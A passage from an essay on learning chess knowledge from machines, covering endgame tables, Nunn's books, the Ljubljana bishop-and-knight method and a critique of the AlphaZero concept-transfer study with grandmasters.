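The experiments don't support Michie and Hayes-Michie's view that this work had shifted the labour of specifying and programming "largely" from people to computers. Duce had reorganised an endgame that experts already understood, and CIGOL had partly recovered a rule that every beginner learns. The group had deliberately started CIGOL at what it called the "easy" end, and people who knew the subject could recognise a good proposal.

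In an ultra-complex chess endgame, a table could replace the human expert for some of the program's questions. If the program proposed that White wins whenever certain conditions hold, the table could check the claim in every position. But it couldn't show whether a new concept was worth having or what to call it, and a human expert might not know either.

Leaving the concepts unnamed is not a good solution. Much later, *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton et al.) reported experiments in which unnamed concepts and program complexity both affected how well people understood a program.

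By 1995 Michie had accepted that structuring a difficult problem still usually required a person, and saw this as an advantage. In one of his examples, from drug design, a program related to CIGOL had studied 55 compounds and produced 59 rules for predicting which of two would be more active. Scientists combined the features that occurred most often into seven rules. These were easier to understand, and about 85 per cent accurate on compounds held back for testing, compared with about 67 per cent for programs working alone. The scientists could do this because the rules used terms they already knew, such as polarity and hydrogen bonds.

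## Teaching people from tables and stronger programs, 1992 to 2026

The scientists who reduced 59 machine-made rules to seven could do it because they already knew the subject. In chess, the English grandmaster John Nunn did similar work by hand. Nunn had taught mathematics at Oxford and was one of the 13 people to whom Roycroft had sent the 71-move win with queen against two bishops. Between 1992 and 1995 he published three books based on Thompson's five-piece tables, covering rook endings, endings without pawns, and endings with bishops and knights.

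### Nunn's books

Nunn (1992) checked every position in *Secrets of Rook Endings* against a database. The book has 320 pages and 534 diagrams and mainly covers king, rook and pawn against king and rook (KRPKR), the ending of David Levy's wagers. Shapiro's manual for king and pawn on a7 against king and rook (KPa7KR) had nine rules. Part of the difference in length is that Nunn was writing for people who wanted to play the ending, while Shapiro's rules only determined who would win.

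In a conference paper, Nunn (1993) set out what a database can do for a human user:

- check and correct what the endgame books say
- analyse an ending after someone has played it
- let a person explore an ending and extend the theory
- reveal general rules that apply widely, though not always
- reduce simple positions to a form that a person could memorise

Niblett had done the first of these with Fine's manual, and Jansen had done the second with Browne's games. Both need only a correct table and a person's writing or play to compare with it. The last two are teaching, which requires a person to supply something the table doesn't contain.

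Nunn treated positions of mutual zugzwang, where each side would be better off if the other had to move, as key to exploring an ending. Suppose White has the king on d6 and a pawn on e6, and Black has the king on d8. If it is Black's turn, the king must go to c8 or e8. From c8 it can't stop the pawn. From e8 it has to move to f7 when the pawn reaches e7, and then the white king goes to d7 and the pawn promotes. If it is White's turn, the game is a draw. If the pawn advances with check, the black king goes to e8, and White must either abandon the pawn or guard it from e6, which is stalemate. If White moves the king instead, the black king can get in front of the pawn.

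A program needs no chess ideas to find all such positions. It searches the table for each arrangement that White wins with Black to move but not with White to move. These positions are a small part of the table that a player can use. Someone who knows that the position above is a mutual zugzwang knows what to aim for and why it matters who arrives first. They can also understand why a king move two or three turns earlier, which seems to waste time, is needed to pass the turn to Black. The table on its own shows only that this move wins and the natural one doesn't.

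Shapiro and Niblett wanted rules that were right in every position, because a program that follows a rule blindly goes wrong at every exception. Nunn's general rules only needed to hold widely, because a human reader can look a few moves ahead and notice when a rule is about to fail. A teacher would accept the shorter KPK tree that was wrong in about two positions. Nunn's advice also covers how to play, so a rule can be useful even if it only narrows the choice to two or three moves.

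This approach leaves the exceptions unexplained, and some endings have many of them. Two decades later Nunn (2013) used the new seven-piece tables to revisit *Rook Endings*, the standard work by Grigory Levenfish and the former world champion Vasily Smyslov. He examined positions with rook and two pawns against rook and pawn, including the kinds of fine point that even experts had overlooked, and found that counter-intuitive ideas were fairly common. Players often reach this ending, and strong analysts had studied it for decades without computers, so neglect can't explain its surprises as it could explain the deep KRKN wins.

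Nunn spoke of memorising only simple positions, which seems the right limit. His books are still the clearest case of a strong player turning tables into advice on a large scale. His analysis should be sound, since he could check it against the tables, but the books can't show how much it improved his readers' play.

### Up to eight pieces

The tables are now far larger than the ones Nunn used. The number of positions grows about 110-fold from six pieces to seven and about 90-fold from seven to eight.

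| Pieces, including kings | Positions | Smallest complete table | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | about 1 gigabyte | complete |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 gigabytes | complete by 2005 |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 terabytes | nearly complete in 2012, complete in 2018 |
| 8 | about 38,000 trillion | about 2,000 terabytes (estimate) | about 1.3 per cent available since 2025 |

A team at Moscow State University made the 2012 tables on the Lomonosov supercomputer. The tables took up 140 terabytes and gave the distance to mate. The 2018 tables, by Ronald de Man and Bojun Guo, are much smaller. They record the number of moves until the next capture or pawn move, which matters under the fifty-move rule, and mark the wins that the rule turns into draws.

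In 2025, Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas made a partial eight-piece table for the free chess site Lichess. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn oppose each other. These are a small fraction of all eight-piece positions, but Lichess estimates that they include about half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games. Work on the rest was still going on in 2026.

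Anyone with an internet connection can now look up the result of any position with seven pieces or fewer, but nobody could absorb all those results by reading them. The seven-piece tables would fill about a trillion pages in the telephone-directory form that van Emden and Vellino imagined, with 400 entries to a page.

### A win of 262 moves

Larger tables also contain longer wins, and the longest ones are the hardest to learn from. In 1991 Stiller solved king, rook and knight against king and two knights (KRNKNN), which players had assumed was generally a draw. The side with the rook wins from 78 per cent of the positions. The longest win takes 243 moves to capture a knight, and mate follows on move 246.

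Later, Thompson built a table for the same ending that counted the moves to mate, and Peter Karrer found a win in it that takes 262 moves. This is longer than the earlier 246 moves because Black is now trying to delay mate, and may give up a knight sooner if the ending that follows takes longer to win. The two lines are identical until White's 205th move, when Black chooses a different reply.

According to ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002), the slightest inaccuracy by White usually leads to an immediate draw. So a player could not win this position with sensible but slightly slow moves, as masters do in queen against rook. Under the fifty-move rule, the position is a draw in any case.

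Tim Krabbé, a Dutch novelist who also writes about chess, played through the moves in 2000 and found them eerie. "It's like being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian," he wrote. He thought a grandmaster would understand them no better than someone who had learned the game the day before.

Krabbé was describing his own reaction, and he spoke for grandmasters without having tested any. But he later gave readers a way to check the claim. The Moscow tables had produced a mate in 549 moves, with queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight. Krabbé printed the positions after moves 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 and asked whether it shouldn't at least be possible to put them in order. To him, all five looked equally far from a win, and Black even seemed freer after 400 moves than after 200. The black king went to corners, edges and the centre with no visible pattern, and the white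 king visited all but 12 squares of the board.

This is a good test because someone who understood the win even roughly would see progress in it. In queen against rook, an ordinary player could probably sort five such positions fairly well, since the defending king tends to start near the centre and finish in a corner. In his catalogue of records, Haworth hoped that someone might one day explain these extreme wins in terms of chess principles. Krabbé replied "Very perhaps, I'm afraid", and said he could never understand at least 1,000 plies of the 549-move win.

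Perfect lines are hard to learn from partly because they need not pass through recognisable stages. The winning side always plays a move that leads to the fastest mate against the best defence, and if two moves do this equally well, the table ranks them the same, even if one is easier for a person to follow. A teacher who wants stages has to look for a different way of winning, which will probably be slower.

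### Goals for the bishop-and-knight mate

In 2009, Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko at the University of Ljubljana worked on teaching people from tables, using the ending of king, bishop and knight against king (KBNK). Bratko had worked on structured induction in Edinburgh and had answered the queries that the program Duce generated about KPa7KR.

KBNK is the hardest of the basic mates. The bishop controls squares of only one colour, and White can force mate only in a corner of that colour. The defending king therefore heads for a corner of the other colour, and White has to drive it out and along the edge. Players who know this can still fail to mate within fifty moves, as Anna Ushenina, then the women's world champion, did against Olga Girya in 2013.

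A program that learns only from positions and verdicts, as ID3 does, has to guess which features of a position matter. In the Ljubljana method, which the group calls argument-based machine learning, the expert also gives reasons, and the program has to use them. It works roughly like this:

1. The program finds a position that its current rules handle badly and shows it to the expert.
2. The expert says what White should try to achieve there, and why that goal suits the position.
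3. The program searches a few moves ahead to find out whether White can force the goal, and uses the table to check whether reaching it brings mate closer.
4. If the expert's reasons also apply to another position where the goal doesn't help, the program shows that position as a counterexample, and the expert refines the reasons.
5. The program builds a general rule that includes the expert's reasons, and looks for the next position that its rules handle badly.

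An expert might say that White should drive the black king along the edge because it is near the wrong corner. The program might reply with a position in which the black king is near the wrong corner but the white knight is too far away to help. The expert would then add that the knight must be close. People find it much easier to respond to a counterexample like this than to write down a full strategy, as Shapiro had found when his experts reacted to a program's mistakes.

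The Ljubljana rules, unlike Shapiro's, give White a list of goals to try in order, starting with the most ambitious. White moves to the next goal if it can't achieve the current one. The goals are to give mate, confine the black king near the correct corner, drive it towards that corner, push it to the edge, and bring White's own pieces closer. Each goal takes only a short search to carry out. This is close to what Michie had meant by a program inside the human window. The group used the rules to produce a textbook chapter with diagrams and example games.

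A player who follows the goals will often play moves that are not the table's best, but the fifty-move rule leaves room for this. The longest KBNK win takes 33 moves with perfect play, so even from there a player can waste 17 moves, or about a third of a move per turn, and still mate in time. The method needs to be easy to recall under pressure and must never let the king escape. Perfect play would mean knowing the best move in each of nearly two million positions, many of which follow no pattern that a player could name. Roycroft's efficiency score in KBBKN would have penalised a method that wastes moves in this way.

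The group showed the material to chess teachers, who thought it suitable for lessons. Teachers know what pupils find confusing, so their opinion is better evidence than that of the KPa7KR judges, who had helped to write the rules. But the teachers already knew how to give this mate, so they might have found the text clear even if a beginner couldn't use it. A stronger test would be whether pupils who had read the chapter could mate against the table within fifty moves.

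KBNK also suited the method unusually well. Books had long taught the mate, and the expert could say what White should be trying to do. The Ljubljana program helped make that knowledge precise and complete. It is less clear that the program would have helped with the fourth phase of KBBKN, where the expert would have had no answer at step 2.

### Concepts from inside AlphaZero

Tables can't cover the middle of a game, when there may be thirty pieces left. The strongest players of such positions are programs like AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice. Its neural network assigns a probability to each move in a position and estimates the result, and a search program uses both to explore the most promising continuations.

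AlphaZero's knowledge is spread over the millions of numbers in its network. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether some of it was unknown to people and whether the best players could learn it. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, appeared in 2025.

When the network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, which has 16,384 entries in layer 19. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector, a list of the same length whose entries are mostly zero. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products.

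To find a concept, they start from a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with a line that it considers clearly worse. If AlphaZero prefers a line because of some concept, the concept should score higher along that line. So they look for the vector *v* that solves

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ₜ is the layer's list of numbers after *t* moves of the preferred line, *z*⁻ₜ is the list after *t* moves of the worse one, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the entries of *v*. Keeping this sum small forces most entries to zero. (A vector of nothing but zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the preferred line has to score higher by some margin.)

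Suppose, for example, that the layer had only three numbers, 2, 5 and 1 on the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 on the worse one. If the margin is 1, the smallest vector that fits is (0, 0, −⅓), which means "keep the third number low". In a second comparison, the preferred line's first number is higher by 1, its second is higher by 2, and its third is equal. The old vector no longer fits, and the smallest one that satisfies both comparisons is (0, ½, 0), or "make the second number high". Real layers have thousands of entries, so a single comparison would leave far too many possible vectors. Schut and colleagues therefore add worse lines that branch off at several points along the preferred one. They also reverse the inequality to find concepts that AlphaZero avoids.

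The researchers chose starting positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would score about 61 per cent against the weaker. AlphaZero learned the ideas that separate them late in its training, so those ideas are unlikely to be elementary.

This procedure produces a great many vectors, and most are useless or familiar. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways.

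**Teachability.** For each concept, they collected other positions, called prototypes, in which the same vector favours AlphaZero's preferred line. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes, tested it on the rest, and compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The pupil learned much more from the prototypes. Within 50 passes through a small set, it reached a level on the concept that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

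The researchers then tested the remaining concepts for novelty. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the basic patterns of activity each collection produced. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of AlphaZero's patterns, and separately from the same number of the grandmasters' patterns. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt it more accurately at every limit they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first stage, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

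The novelty filter is weaker than its name suggests. It compares how AlphaZero's network represents AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games. The network had trained on games like AlphaZero's, so it would not be surprising if it represented their positions in more detail. The difference was also small. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns and the grandmasters' games 7,857, about 5 per cent fewer. A grandmaster can also understand an idea but rarely have occasion to play it. So the filter can show that an idea is rare in human games, but only players can say whether it is new to them.

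### What four grandmasters learned

The players who took part were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the preprint. All have held a world title of some kind. Their scores were published without names.

Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, four for each of three or four concepts. Next they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred lines. Finally they tried new positions for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which positions shared a concept. Each grandmaster received different concepts, 13 across the group.

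| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +1 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +11 |

All four did better afterwards, and their combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

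In one position, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then moved it back to e3. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out better, because the pawn's advance has weakened the black king. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. In another position for this concept, White eventually pushes the pawn in front of its own king, which players learn not to do. The grandmaster missed both ideas, and found none of the four moves for this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

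The scores are encouraging but not conclusive. The positions after the lesson were different from the ones before it. Schut and colleagues assigned them at random to prevent bias, but with only four for each concept, the later set could still have been slightly easier by chance, which could account for a gain. The grandmasters may also have learned to expect strange answers from these puzzles. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, but suggest that such experienced players look for unobvious moves anyway. They may be right, but a comparison group could have settled the question. The pupil network's test included a comparison with training on random positions. If some grandmasters had studied random AlphaZero positions and improved by as much, the gains would have had little to do with the concepts.

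The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the changes for the 13 concepts are whole numbers that add up to 11, with eight rises and two falls, so the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, not seven times. If a concept that changed were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the ten would rise about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and say that firm conclusions would need a larger one.

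Unlike with an endgame table, "solved" here means only that the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so its move is probably good, but no one has proved that it is best or that a different move by the grandmaster was worse. These scores therefore measure agreement with a stronger player, whereas Roycroft's score in KBBKN measured how well he played.

If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them without a readable rule. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop move and the pawn push as using the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and preventive aims, often by placing the pieces better. That would fit much of good chess, and they admit that it is not clear exactly what the two positions have in common. They also drew a graph linking their concepts to known ones. It connected this concept to gaining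 space and recapturing material, but didn't give players a rule they could apply either.

Chess players have always learned partly from examples, although Michie had assumed that a person needed a concept they could understand and check in their head. Trainers commonly give pupils a set of puzzles on one theme, and a pupil can pick up the theme without being able to define it, as Michie himself believed experts did. Teaching this way can avoid the naming problem that stopped Muggleton's programs in harder domains, but nobody can inspect what the pupil has learned. A player who draws the wrong lesson from AlphaZero's bishop move, for example that provoking a pawn is always worth a move, has no written rule to compare it with.

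Schut and colleagues suggest that grandmasters and AlphaZero differ mainly in what they expect to matter. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and moves more readily from one side of the board to the other. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with a rook to continue an attack on the king, but AlphaZero brings its queen back to c1 to regroup on the opposite wing. Their aims also differ, because AlphaZero learned to play the best move, while people play opponents who get tired and run short of time. Some of AlphaZero's ideas may therefore be right but still poor practical choices for a person, who must also find all the follow-up moves.

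Schut and colleagues proposed letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero during the lesson and see its replies. The grandmasters had seen only its preferred lines, which show why its move works but often not why theirs fails. Lawrence Day and Hans Berliner had wanted something similar from Thompson's table in Toronto.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied how a grandmaster-level network with 270 million parameters represents human chess ideas. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre or a well-placed knight with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. They take this to mean that the network drifts towards representations that are alien to people. It could also mean that the layers closest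 to the choice of a move discard information that is no longer needed. If the first explanation is right, the deeper layers may contain something for players to learn, but measurements of the network alone can't show which is right.
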